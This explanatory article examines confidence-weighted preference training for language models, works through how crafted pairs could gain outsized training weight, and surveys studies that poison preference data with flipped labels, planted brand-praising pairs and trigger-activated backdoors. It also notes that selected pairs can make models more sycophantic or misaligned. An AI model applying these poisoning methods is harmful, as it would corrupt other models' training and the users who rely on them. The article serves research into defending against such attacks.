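# How confidence-weighted preference training can be gamed

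## How preference training uses an annotator's confidence

Preference training is a stage in making a chatbot. Developers give a language model pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair with a label for the better answer, and adjust the model until it favours the better kind. Some methods also give a comparison more weight when the labeller was confident and less when the labeller was unsure. This helps as long as confident labels are more likely to be right, but it also gives extra influence to anyone or anything that can make the labeller confident in the wrong answer. That could be an outside supplier of training data, or the model being trained, since optimization pushes it towards whatever wins approval.

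*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) includes a case in which a small language model's confident label contradicts a human one. A user has written that they would like to get away with not paying their taxes. One reply, apparently from later in the conversation, reads "You can download it from your browser." The other gives a web address and promises more information to show that the thing is safe to use. A human annotator preferred the reply with the web address. The small model, labelling the same pair, chose the other reply with a confidence of 0.9999 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the pair counts in training at almost full weight with the human's preference reversed. The model also disagreed with a human label on a pair about whether the chatbot was a robot, but its confidence was only 0.0038, so that pair gets less than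 a two-hundredth of the weight.

Afzali and colleagues use the tax pair to argue the opposite, that the extra weight is desirable because a high score picks out pairs whose responses clearly differ. Some of their other examples support this. On a question about red ant stings, the small model preferred a reply that suggested a cold compress to one that mostly warned about irritant creams, which seems reasonable. Human labels also contain mistakes. But the near-certainty about the tax pair has no obvious basis.

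### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). The annotator supplies the label and can be a person, a small model trained for the job, or an LLM judge (a language model asked to grade or compare responses). The policy is the language model that learns from the pairs.

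*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the classic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for each response. Finally, the model from the first step, now called the policy, generates responses, and reinforcement learning adjusts it so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model.

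To get from pairs to scores, most developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of an annotator preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The difference between the two scores in a pair is the margin. Training the reward model means minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the label:

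loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model already scores the chosen response 3 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.05 and the pair has little effect on training. If it scores the chosen response 3 points lower, the loss is 3.05 and training pushes hard to reverse the order, whether or not the label is correct. This plain form of the loss remains in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used it, with no weights on the pairs, to train a 72-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences.

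Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does away with the separate reward model and uses the policy's own probabilities as scores. It needs a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, the reference model. Write p(y) for the probability that the policy gives to a response y, and p₀(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to it. The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) as the score:

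loss = −log σ( β log[p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)] − β log[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)] )

The score comes from the reinforcement-learning objective, in which the policy maximizes its reward minus β times a measure of its distance from the reference model. β controls how far the policy can drift from that model. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's.

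Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The update is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair opposite to the label, but it does not depend on how reliable the label is. Lambert notes that, in this sense, DPO weights every pair equally. Even when annotators have recorded how much better one response was, developers usually keep only which one was preferred. Meta included preference strength in the reward-model loss for Llama 2 but removed it for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank with scale. In the September 2026 edition, Lambert still does not count using preference strength as standard practice.

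### Weighting pairs by a small model's confidence

Afzali and colleagues' method, Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization (CW-PO), adds a factor for the label's reliability. It extends *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, in which Tao and Li (2025) used a small language model to label pairs for a larger one without adjusting for the labels' reliability.

CW-PO starts by training the annotator. The researchers randomly select some of the human-labeled pairs in a preference dataset, normally 30%. They replace the last layer of a small language model with one that outputs a single score, then train the whole model on those pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Their annotators were OPT-125M, with 125 million parameters, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, with about half a billion.

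The annotator then scores both responses in each of the remaining pairs. Whichever response scores higher becomes the chosen one, and the human labels on those pairs play no further part. Last, the larger policy trains on the new labels, with each pair's loss multiplied by a confidence weight C. If m is the annotator's margin, the score of the response it chose minus the score of the one it rejected, then

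C = 2 × (σ(m) − 0.5)

Since the annotator always chooses the higher-scoring response, m is never negative and C runs from 0 to 1. A margin of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.24, 1 gives 0.46, 2 gives 0.76, and 5 gives 0.99. The tax pair must have had a margin of almost 10.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(m) is the probability q that the annotator's label is right. C equals 2q − 1, which is the chance that the label is right minus the chance that it is wrong. A label with q = 0.8 has an 80% chance of pushing the policy in the right direction and a 20% chance of pushing it in the wrong direction, so its weight is 0.6. This works only if the annotator is calibrated, meaning that labels with q = 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Afzali and colleagues call C "well-calibrated", but the formula guarantees only that C stays between 0 and 1. Calibration depends on how often the annotator is right about the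 particular pairs it labels.

The weight can multiply any loss that works pair by pair. Afzali and colleagues tried it with DPO and with two relatives: IPO, which drives the gap between the two responses towards a fixed target instead of widening it without end, and rDPO, which corrects for an assumed share of flipped labels (10% here). They used three datasets. HH-RLHF holds crowdworkers' judgements of which chatbot reply is more helpful or more harmless, TL;DR concerns summaries of Reddit posts, and UltraFeedback Binarized covers general instructions. Their measure is the share of test prompts on which a separate, pretrained reward model scores the trained policy's response above the response of the same model before preference training. The averages over the three datasets, in per cent, were:

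| Policy and loss | Dataset's own labels | Tao and Li's method | CW-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B, DPO | 58.4 | 57.9 | 60.3 |
| OPT-13B, IPO | 58.3 | 57.9 | 61.5 |
| OPT-13B, rDPO | 56.3 | 55.5 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DPO | 73.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, IPO | 74.6 | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rDPO | 73.5 | 74.6 | 77.3 |

CW-PO has the best average in every row and the best result in 15 of the 18 combinations of policy, loss and dataset. Its advantage tends to shrink as the policy grows. On HH-RLHF, a Qwen policy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 63.3% with weighted annotator labels and 53.4% with human labels. At 14 billion parameters, the scores were 80.6% and 78.8%, and Tao and Li's unweighted method scored higher than both, at 81.4%.

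In the result given in the paper's abstract, CW-PO reached 70.3% with human labels on only 20% of the pairs, against 69.7% for ordinary DPO with human labels on all of them. Like all the paper's main results, this comparison uses one training run per method. HH-RLHF has 3,805 test prompts after length filtering, so the standard error of each figure would be about 0.7 points even if the test had used every prompt. On this evidence, the two methods perform about equally well, which would still be a large reduction in human labelling. In a similar comparison with 30% of the human labels, CW-PO won on average, though OPT-1.3B did better on the full HH-RLHF data with all the human labels (71.9% against 69.9%). The spreads that Afzali and colleagues report come from splitting the test set in three, so they reflect variation between prompts but not between training runs.

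The weights' share of the gain is harder to determine. The annotators in Tao and Li's method learn from a different loss, and in the tests of Afzali and colleagues, annotators trained that way agreed with human labels only 52% to 57% of the time, compared with 63% to 69% for the Bradley-Terry annotators in CW-PO. The gap between the last two columns of the table therefore reflects both better labels and weighting. A cleaner test keeps the Bradley-Terry annotator and changes only the weight formula. A Qwen policy averaged 72.7% over HH-RLHF and its two subsets with C as the weight, and 69.4% with plain σ(m), which never falls below 0.5 and so gives even the most uncertain pairs half weight. This is decent evidence that giving less weight to uncertain pairs helps, though it again comes from single runs.

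The 63% to 69% agreement means that the annotator contradicts the human label on roughly a third of all pairs. Increasing the annotator's size from half a billion to 7 billion parameters raised average agreement only from 62.5% to 65.7%. Policies trained on such labels can still beat policies trained on human ones, and noise in the human labels may be part of the reason. A small model fitted to thousands of judgements could smooth out individual lapses.

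Another possible reason is that the scorer is itself a reward model, so any preference it shares with the annotator counts as quality. Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained in the style of Tao and Li, agreed with people on 52.6% of HH-RLHF pairs, barely better than chance, yet a policy trained on labels of that kind had the highest score in the comparison, 81.4%. A high score on this measure evidently does not require labels that people would endorse. Each policy is also compared with its own starting point, which varies because the initial fine-tuning imitates whichever responses the labels mark as chosen. Two further checks favour CW-PO, though both also rely on a model's judgement. With GPT-4 as judge, CW-PO had an average lead of 4.7 points over the best alternative. In a direct comparison between 7-billion-parameter Qwen policies, the CW-PO policy's responses scored higher than those of the policy trained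 on human labels on more than half the prompts in each of four datasets. However, the "human" labels in UltraFeedback Binarized are derived from GPT-4's scores.

### Keeping only the most confident pairs

Before they settled on weights, Afzali and colleagues ranked the pairs by the annotator's margin and discarded those below a cut-off. On HH-RLHF and its two subsets, OPT-1.3B averaged 70.0% when trained on the most confident 30% of pairs, 66.7% when trained on all of the annotator's labels, and 65.7% when trained on human labels. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy averaged 66.9%, 60.8% and 60.4% respectively. The finding that training on only the annotator's most confident labels worked better than training on all of them led the team to CW-PO.

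They prefer weights to a cut-off because the best cut-off varies by dataset and nobody knows it in advance, and too strict a cut-off leaves too little data to train on. They also report that weighting performs better, averaging 72.3% across both policies, compared with 68.5% for keeping only the top 30%.

That comparison is less reliable than it looks because the two methods' figures match sets of runs with different baselines. With human labels, OPT-1.3B scored 64.4% on HH-RLHF in the runs that match the filtering figures and 71.5% in the runs that match the weighting figures. For the Qwen policy, the two baselines are 61.8% and 71.1%. These gaps of seven to nine points are larger than weighting's lead over filtering on that dataset, which is two to four points. Filtering comes out ahead when each method is measured against the baseline from its own set of runs. The practical argument about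 cut-offs still holds, but the claim that weighting works better needs to be retested with both methods run under the same conditions.

Filtering and weighting both depend on the annotator being right more often when its margin is large. CW-PO visibly breaks down in one setting, where Afzali and colleagues had the policy produce new responses during training and the small annotator label and weight them immediately. On HH-RLHF, a Qwen policy with 3 billion parameters reached 55.1% this way, compared with 85.3% when a dedicated reward model replaced the annotator. On TL;DR, the figures were 46.2% and 66.9%. They attribute this to the policy's new responses being unlike anything in the annotator's training data, which leaves the annotator unable to tell good responses from bad ones. The formula still gives every such pair a weight between 0 and 1, even when the annotator can't judge it.

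### When people state the strength of their preference

Human annotators can supply the weight themselves. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked three to five people to compare each pair of responses and to say whether the better one was slightly better, better or much better. These answers count as strengths of 1, 2 and 3. The researchers, most of them at Nvidia, averaged the three closest judgements and rounded the result. They dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart, and pairs whose average came out at zero. That left 7,118 pairs. Their loss, Scaled Bradley-Terry, multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength s:

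loss = −s × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The effect resembles training the reward model on a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once. The Llama 2 loss instead subtracts s from the margin inside the sigmoid, so stronger preferences require a wider margin for the same loss. If the reward model ranks a "much better" pair correctly with a margin of 1, the Llama 2 loss is still 2.13, compared with 0.94 for Scaled Bradley-Terry.

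Strength of preference is not quite the same as confidence, because someone can be certain that one answer is only slightly better. On the questionnaire, annotators report how large the difference is, and the loss uses their reports much as CW-PO uses the annotator's certainty.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested the scaled loss on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons in which a reward model should prefer the better response. Their 70-billion-parameter reward models scored 92.7% with the scaled loss and 91.5% with either the plain loss or the Llama 2 variant. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the scaled loss scored 93.7% and the plain loss 92.7%. They picked the best version of each model by its RewardBench score, so differences of about a point call for some caution. Keeping the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely also lowered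 the score by one point, which suggests that removing those pairs mattered about as much as the weights did. They also applied the weights to DPO, where the three losses scored within the margin of error of one another on two of the three chatbot benchmarks.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) say that RewardBench is no longer relevant for the best reward models, because scores had passed 95% and formatting gives away the answer in some of its pairs. They still used the scaled loss, citing the 2024 comparison. Reward models trained on their new dataset of 40,476 samples reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two harder tests, about ten points above the best earlier results. These scores are weak evidence about the effect of the loss weights, because the dataset was also larger and the base model newer.

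In the 2025 data, the strength of preference that annotators stated differed by supplier. Annotators from Scale AI mostly gave firm verdicts, with peaks near "better" in both directions. Annotators from Translated, who worked on the multilingual part, clustered around no difference. The researchers suspect that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to judge more strongly, though easier multilingual prompts could also explain the pattern. If they are right, two pairs with the same difference in quality can get different weights because the annotators worked for different suppliers.

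*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) raises the more basic objection that nobody has a model of how people choose these strength labels. The weights 1, 2 and 3 are a convention, whereas the weight in CW-PO at least follows from a stated probability. No theory of human judgement implies that "much better" should count exactly three times as much as "slightly better". The paper favours ordinal regression, a statistical method that models graded answers directly and learns its parameters from the data.

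Wang and colleagues give a reason to expect heavier weights to fall on better labels. They argue that people make more mistakes when two responses are nearly equal than when one is much better. The scaled loss gives these error-prone slight preferences the least weight, so it should suffer less from annotation errors than the plain loss (some other losses do the opposite and give confident pairs less weight). Wang and colleagues don't count the errors at each level of strength, but their reasoning is plausible, and it is close to the reason CW-PO would work. It applies to honest errors, which people make because a comparison is hard. An annotator who means to mislead chooses the strength of a preference as well as its direction, and can mark the worse response as "much better" even on the easiest pair.

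## How much influence a high-confidence pair gains

Under the scaled loss, a dishonest "much better" counts three times as much as an honest "slightly better", and this is the maximum ratio. CW-PO has no such limit because its weights go down to zero. If someone writes or selects a pair's text to make the annotator confident (a crafted pair), the influence that pair gains depends on how unsure the annotator is about all the other pairs.

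### Why the weight makes sense for honest labels

If a label is right with probability q, its CW-PO weight is 2q − 1. The same weight can be derived from the DPO gradient, which is the direction and size of the change that a pair makes to the policy. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) expresses the expected gradient under unreliable labels as a mix of two gradients, one for the correctly labelled pair and one for the same pair reversed. A similar mix gives the best guess at the correct update when only the label and q are known: q times the gradient of the pair as labelled, plus (1 − q) times the gradient of the pair reversed. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so reversing a pair exactly reverses its gradient, and the mix equals 2q − 1 times the ordinary gradient.

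This stops being exact once the policy has learned something. If ρ is the probability that the policy's own DPO scores give to the label, the pair as labelled pushes with strength 1 − ρ and the reversed pair pushes back with strength ρ. The mix therefore has strength q(1 − ρ) − (1 − q)ρ, which simplifies to q − ρ. For a label with q = 0.8, that reaches zero when ρ is also 0.8. CW-PO still has strength 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 at that point, so training keeps moving ρ towards 1 even though the label has a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

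Stopping at q is not clearly better, though. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares conservative DPO, which has strength q − ρ, with a loss that multiplies the policy's margin by 2q − 1 inside the sigmoid. Conservative DPO did worse when most labels were only modestly confident. One problem is that when a label is near 50%, conservative DPO pushes the two responses towards equal scores, whereas the other loss gives the pair almost no weight.

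*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) starts from a different model, in which each label has its own unknown reliability, but its gradient also begins at 2q − 1 times the DPO gradient. When the reliability falls below one half, the pair pushes the policy in the opposite direction. CW-PO can't do this because its lowest possible weight is zero, whereas a label that is certainly wrong should have a weight of −1.

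### Calibration on pairs that someone has chosen

All of this assumes that q is calibrated on the pairs in use, which can't be judged from the probabilities alone. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the Qwen-2.5-32B model had a calibration error of 26.7% on RewardBench, compared with 5.2% for a version trained as a probabilistic reward model.

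Margins can be a good guide on ordinary data. *WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error below 3% on the normal-difficulty part of RM-Bench, and setting a minimum margin worked well for filtering out uncertain predictions. But the researchers had first rescaled the margins, multiplying them by one fitted number and adding another, whereas CW-PO puts the annotator's raw margin into the sigmoid. If raw margins were twice as large as they should be, a pair with a margin of 4 would get a weight of 0.96 instead of 0.76.

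Rescaling doesn't protect against an attacker, because calibration is an average over many pairs. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with weather forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on two equally common kinds of day, and it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other. The forecast is calibrated overall but wrong for both kinds.

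Crafted pairs can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose 1,000 labels have a margin of 4, or 98.2% confidence. If 990 are honest and calibrated, about 972 of those will be right. If the other ten are crafted and all wrong, overall accuracy is 97.2%, one point below the stated confidence. Few auditors would treat that as a problem, yet each of the ten wrong labels has a weight of 0.96.

*Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested models that choose an action after reading a page. When the page contained poisoned evidence, the models were right 36.6% of the time, with a mean confidence of 76.0%. Their confidence remained fairly accurate in some of the low ranges but was inaccurate in the high ones. A stricter confidence threshold rejected more predictions but did not reliably remove the errors caused by the poisoned evidence. The experiment did not involve preference training, so it is only an analogy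 for preference labels, but it is worrying because CW-PO gives more weight to high-confidence pairs.

### The weight share of crafted pairs

A group's weight share is the fraction of all the confidence weight in a dataset that falls on that group. Suppose a dataset has N pairs and a fraction r of them are crafted. If crafted pairs have a mean weight a and honest pairs a mean weight h, the crafted pairs hold a total weight of rNa and the honest pairs hold (1 − r)Nh. N cancels, and the weight share of the crafted pairs is

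s = ra / (ra + (1 − r)h)

A pair's share of the total weight matters more than the total itself. Afzali and colleagues trained their policies with AdamW, which divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient size. Halving every weight in the dataset would therefore change little, but moving weight from one group of pairs to another changes what the policy learns.

For a worked example, give every honest pair an annotator margin of 0.5 and every crafted pair a margin of 4. The weights are 0.245 and 0.964. If 1% of the pairs are crafted, then

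s = 0.01 × 0.964 / (0.01 × 0.964 + 0.99 × 0.245) = 0.038

so 1% of the pairs hold 3.8% of the weight.

The honest figure is about what one would expect from annotators like those in CW-PO. If an annotator is calibrated, the average of 2q − 1 over its labels is 2a − 1, where a is its accuracy. If the human labels are taken as correct, 63% to 69% agreement with them would give a mean weight between 0.26 and 0.38.

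Keeping only the most confident 30% of pairs has a similar effect. If all the crafted pairs are kept, their share of the remaining data is r/0.3, so 1% becomes 3.3%. The table gives the crafted pairs' share for other amounts, with a weight of 0.964 for every crafted pair.

| Crafted pairs in the dataset | Weighting, honest mean 0.245 | Weighting, honest mean 0.38 | Keeping the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
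| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 17.2% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| 10% | 30.4% | 22.0% | 33.3% |
| 20% | 49.6% | 38.8% | 66.7% |

Neither filtering nor weighting is safer in every case. Filtering is easier for an attacker to exploit in one way, because a crafted pair only has to clear the cut-off to count as much as any other. But weighting gives some influence to pairs that filtering would discard for falling just below the cut-off.

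Dividing s by r gives a / (ra + (1 − r)h), which is close to a/h when r is small. Since a can't exceed 1, a small group of crafted pairs can gain at most a factor of 1/h. This limit is about 4 when the honest mean is 0.245 and 2.6 when it is 0.38. It would be only 1.25 for an annotator that was overconfident about everything and gave honest pairs an average weight of 0.8. An annotator with appropriately low confidence on hard pairs therefore leaves more room for anyone who can raise its confidence on crafted ones.

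The influence gained also depends on the weighting formula. With plain σ(m), the margins in the example give weights of 0.62 and 0.98, so the crafted 1% of pairs holds only 1.6% of the total weight. Plain σ(m) also did worse when Afzali and colleagues compared the two formulas, so some of the benefit and some of the exposure probably come from giving uncertain pairs very small weights. However, exposure can increase without much added benefit. A third formula they tested, one fifth of the margin capped at 1, scored only slightly better than plain σ(m) but would give the crafted pairs 7.5% of the weight.

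### What the weight share leaves out

A share of 3.8% does not mean 3.8% of the influence on the policy. The weight is only one of the things that decide how hard a pair pushes, and in DPO the push is

weight × (1 − ρ) × β × (gradient of log p(chosen) − gradient of log p(rejected))

A pair's gradient can be large or small whatever its weight, so two pairs with equal weights can move the policy by very different amounts. Zhu and colleagues find that the harm from unreliable labels depends on the chance of a flip multiplied by the size of the gradient. A confidently wrong label therefore does little harm if the pair's gradient is tiny.

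A pair's influence also depends on the direction in which it pushes the policy. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies label flips in a simplified, log-linear form of DPO. Before a flip, the pair pushes with strength 1 − ρ in one direction, and afterwards with strength ρ in the other, so the total change is always 1, however much the policy has learned. An attacker can therefore treat each possible flip as a fixed vector and look for a small set of vectors that add up to the desired change. Whether such a set exists depends on the geometry of the pairs. A confidence weight makes each vector longer or shorter, but the pair's weight share doesn't determine the vector's direction.

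Honest pairs also cancel one another out. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pairs are crafted, and that each honest pair nudges some behaviour up or down by one unit at random. The 9,900 honest pairs typically leave a net push of about 100 units, the square root of 9,900. The 100 crafted pairs also push by 100 units, because they all push the same way. With the weights from the worked example, the crafted pairs push by 96 units and the honest pairs by about 24. The assumption of random nudges suits a behaviour that the honest data barely touches, such as praising a certain brand. It would be badly wrong for a behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests, where thousands of honest pairs push in the same direction.

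Some evidence suggests that a poisoning attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents compromised models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, but they did not test preference pairs. If the pattern holds there too, adding honest pairs would reduce the attacker's share of the total weight without making the attack much less dangerous.

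The omitted factor, 1 − ρ, works against the attacker. It is 0.5 at the start of training and shrinks as the policy learns the pair. Once the policy's DPO margin on a crafted pair reaches 3, the factor is 0.047, so even with a weight of 0.964 the pair's gradient is scaled by only 0.046. An honest pair that the policy hasn't learned yet, with a weight of 0.245, has its gradient scaled by 0.12. But by then the policy has already learned the crafted pair. More generally, with enough training the policy eventually learns a pair at almost any weight if nothing else in the data contradicts it, so weights matter most when pairs conflict or training is short.

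### Correct labels can also do harm

The discussion so far has assumed that the crafted label is wrong. High weights can also do damage when every label is right, either because the better response has an unwanted feature or because the weight falls on a lopsided mix of topics. Calibration helps only with wrong labels, so these cases need to be treated separately.

When the labels are wrong, a q calibrated on the crafted pairs themselves would remove their weight, at least in principle, but such a q is hard to get. Relying on agreement among several models may not help, because, as *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) points out, the members of an ensemble may agree on the wrong preference. Confirming that they have done so on a given pair requires the true preference, which the annotator was supposed to replace.

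A bundled trait is an unwanted feature that accompanies real quality. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model to write good answers that mention "AI" and poorer answers that don't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting preference pairs, only the chosen response contained the keyword, while the reverse happened in 0.1%. GPT-4.1 did not favor the keyword itself, and a survey of human annotators produced a similar pattern. The labels were right about quality, but they recorded only which response was better, not why. Hahm and colleagues didn't use confidence weights. Adding them would probably make the problem worse, because annotators are more confident when the gap in quality is wide. A perfectly calibrated annotator would give these pairs nearly full weight, and that weight would apply to the keyword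 as well as the quality.

Weighting can skew the mix of topics even without an attacker. Suppose a calibrated annotator is right 95% of the time on the easy half of a dataset and 60% of the time on the contested half. The mean weights are 0.9 and 0.2, so the easy half gets 82% of the total weight. The policy then learns mostly from easy questions, even though each pair is weighted correctly. Someone can produce the same skew on purpose by supplying many clear-cut pairs on a favourite topic.

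In a related test, Afzali and colleagues varied the mix of human-labelled data that the annotator learned from and kept the policy's own pairs evenly split between harmlessness and helpfulness. When only 20% of the annotator's data concerned harmlessness, the policy trained with weights fell 4.4 points on harmlessness, from 60.5% to 56.1%, and rose 3.5 points on helpfulness, from 63.6% to 67.1%. Without weights, harmlessness fell 4.9 points and helpfulness rose 3.5. They conclude that weighting makes the policy much less sensitive to imbalance, but the methods differ by about a point at most. An annotator with little training on harmlessness also presumably labels those pairs less accurately, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of weighting correct labels.

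In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) gave a language model an instruction, such as to answer in Spanish, and measured how much this raised the probability of the chosen response in each pair relative to the rejected one. They kept the highest-scoring pairs from an ordinary preference dataset that contained no Spanish. A second model trained on those pairs answered in Spanish. They attribute this to tiny correlations between almost every pair and the target behaviour, which roughly cancel in the full dataset but add up in the selected subset. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied the same selection method to another preference dataset, Tulu 2.5, and produced models that were more sycophantic or more misaligned than models trained on a random subset.

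These experiments show that choosing which pairs count is enough to steer a model. No labels were changed, so checking them would not reveal the steering. A confidence weight also controls which pairs count, but by degree, so CW-PO would have a serious problem if the annotator's margins correlated with some hidden behaviour, whether by chance or because an attacker arranged it. However, the experiments selected pairs using a score built for the purpose, which is far more precise than an annotator's confidence, and it is unknown how much of the effect would remain with confidence weights.

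### No direct attack so far

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published attack in which someone crafts pairs to gain a high weight in a confidence-weighted preference method. In the closest test, Afzali and colleagues poisoned the human-labelled data used to train the annotator in their own method. This corrupts the annotator's judgement, so the test does not show how easily an outsider could write pairs that an uncorrupted annotator would label with high confidence.

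Other studies attack preference training that does not use confidence weights. *TPO* (2026) reverses 10% to 40% of the labels in a dataset about emotions, either at random or by a margin-based rule, and compares DPO with several variants designed to withstand noise. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also concerns reversed labels. *DPOison-VL* (2026) is closer to an attack with crafted pairs, because it changes images imperceptibly and leaves the preference labels valid. It targets vision-language models trained with standard DPO and leaves DPO variants to future work.

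The weight shares above are therefore only calculations of exposure, and nobody has measured how often such an attack would succeed. A direct test would train two policies on the same pairs and the same annotator's labels, one with confidence weights and one without, and compare how much of the crafted behaviour each learns. The difference could be much smaller than the factor of four, or larger if the crafted pairs all push in the same direction.

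## Poisoned labels and the annotators trained on them

Preference training could be sabotaged before anyone added confidence weights. Since 2023, several teams have shown that a small share of flipped labels or planted pairs can make a chatbot favour a company, write needlessly long answers, or comply with harmful requests that contain a secret word. CW-PO discards the human labels on most pairs, including any that were flipped. But the labels it keeps have more influence, because they train the annotator that labels everything else.

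### Who can alter a label, and why

A hired annotator sees a prompt with two responses and can change only the label. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most realistic attacker. Someone who contributes to a public dataset can do more, including writing new pairs. Anyone who can edit the prompts can also plant a trigger, a word or phrase that switches on the unwanted behaviour. A model that responds to the trigger has a backdoor and can seem normal when the trigger is absent.

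Flipping a label swaps the chosen and rejected responses. In DPO, the policy then learns directly to prefer the worse one. With a separate reward model, the flip distorts the scores that the policy later trains on. One flip among thousands of pairs does very little, so attackers flip pairs that have something in common.

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes RankPoison, an attack that makes a model give longer answers. These cost users more because commercial services usually charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). RankPoison flips labels on pairs where people preferred the shorter response. It favours pairs with a large difference in length and a small difference in the score from a clean reward model, so that the flips lengthen answers without undoing much of the safety training.

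Researchers flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset, trained a reward model on the result, and used it to train LLaMA-7B with the reinforcement-learning algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO). The poisoned model wrote a longer answer than the clean one on 73.1% of prompts, compared with 57.1% when they flipped randomly chosen labels that favoured shorter responses. Average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens. The reward model's accuracy at picking the safer response fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. In a version with a trigger, the researchers flipped labels only for pairs whose question contained "How". The resulting model wrote longer answers to 70.2% of questions that began with the word and 54.4% of other prompts.

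Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, added new pairs instead. The attacker might be a marketing team that wants a chatbot to praise its product or criticize a competitor's. They picked six targets, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, and had a language model rewrite good replies to mention the target favourably or unfavourably. In some of the added pairs, the planted reply was the chosen one. In others, a reply with the opposite sentiment was the rejected one. They added 2,000 pairs to a dataset of 44,000 taken from HH-RLHF, and 3,500 to the 349,000 pairs of Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which come from Reddit votes.

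The researchers tested how often the reward models chose the planted reply over the reply that people had originally preferred, a comparison that the planted pairs did not contain. On the HH-RLHF data, the clean model chose the favourable planted reply 30.5% of the time, and the poisoned model chose it 95.2% of the time. For unfavourable mentions, the rates were 13.9% and 80.4%. Both models had 71.8% accuracy on ordinary pairs, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the poisoning.

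Baumgärtner and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the policy on these responses. One round was enough to double the frequency of the wanted mentions in most of their experiments.

### How much data a backdoor needs

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, whereas PPO-based training needs at least 4%, a figure from an earlier study by Rando and Tramèr.

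The dataset was the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, with 42,537 pairs, so 0.5% is about 212 pairs. In each poisoned pair, the researchers added a trigger to the end of the prompt and flipped the label so that the more harmful response became the chosen one. They either picked these pairs at random or ranked them using a policy already trained on the clean data, taking the pairs with the largest DPO margin in favour of the correct label. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the answers to triggered prompts from 1 to 5. For Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data, the average ratings were:

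| Share of pairs poisoned | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

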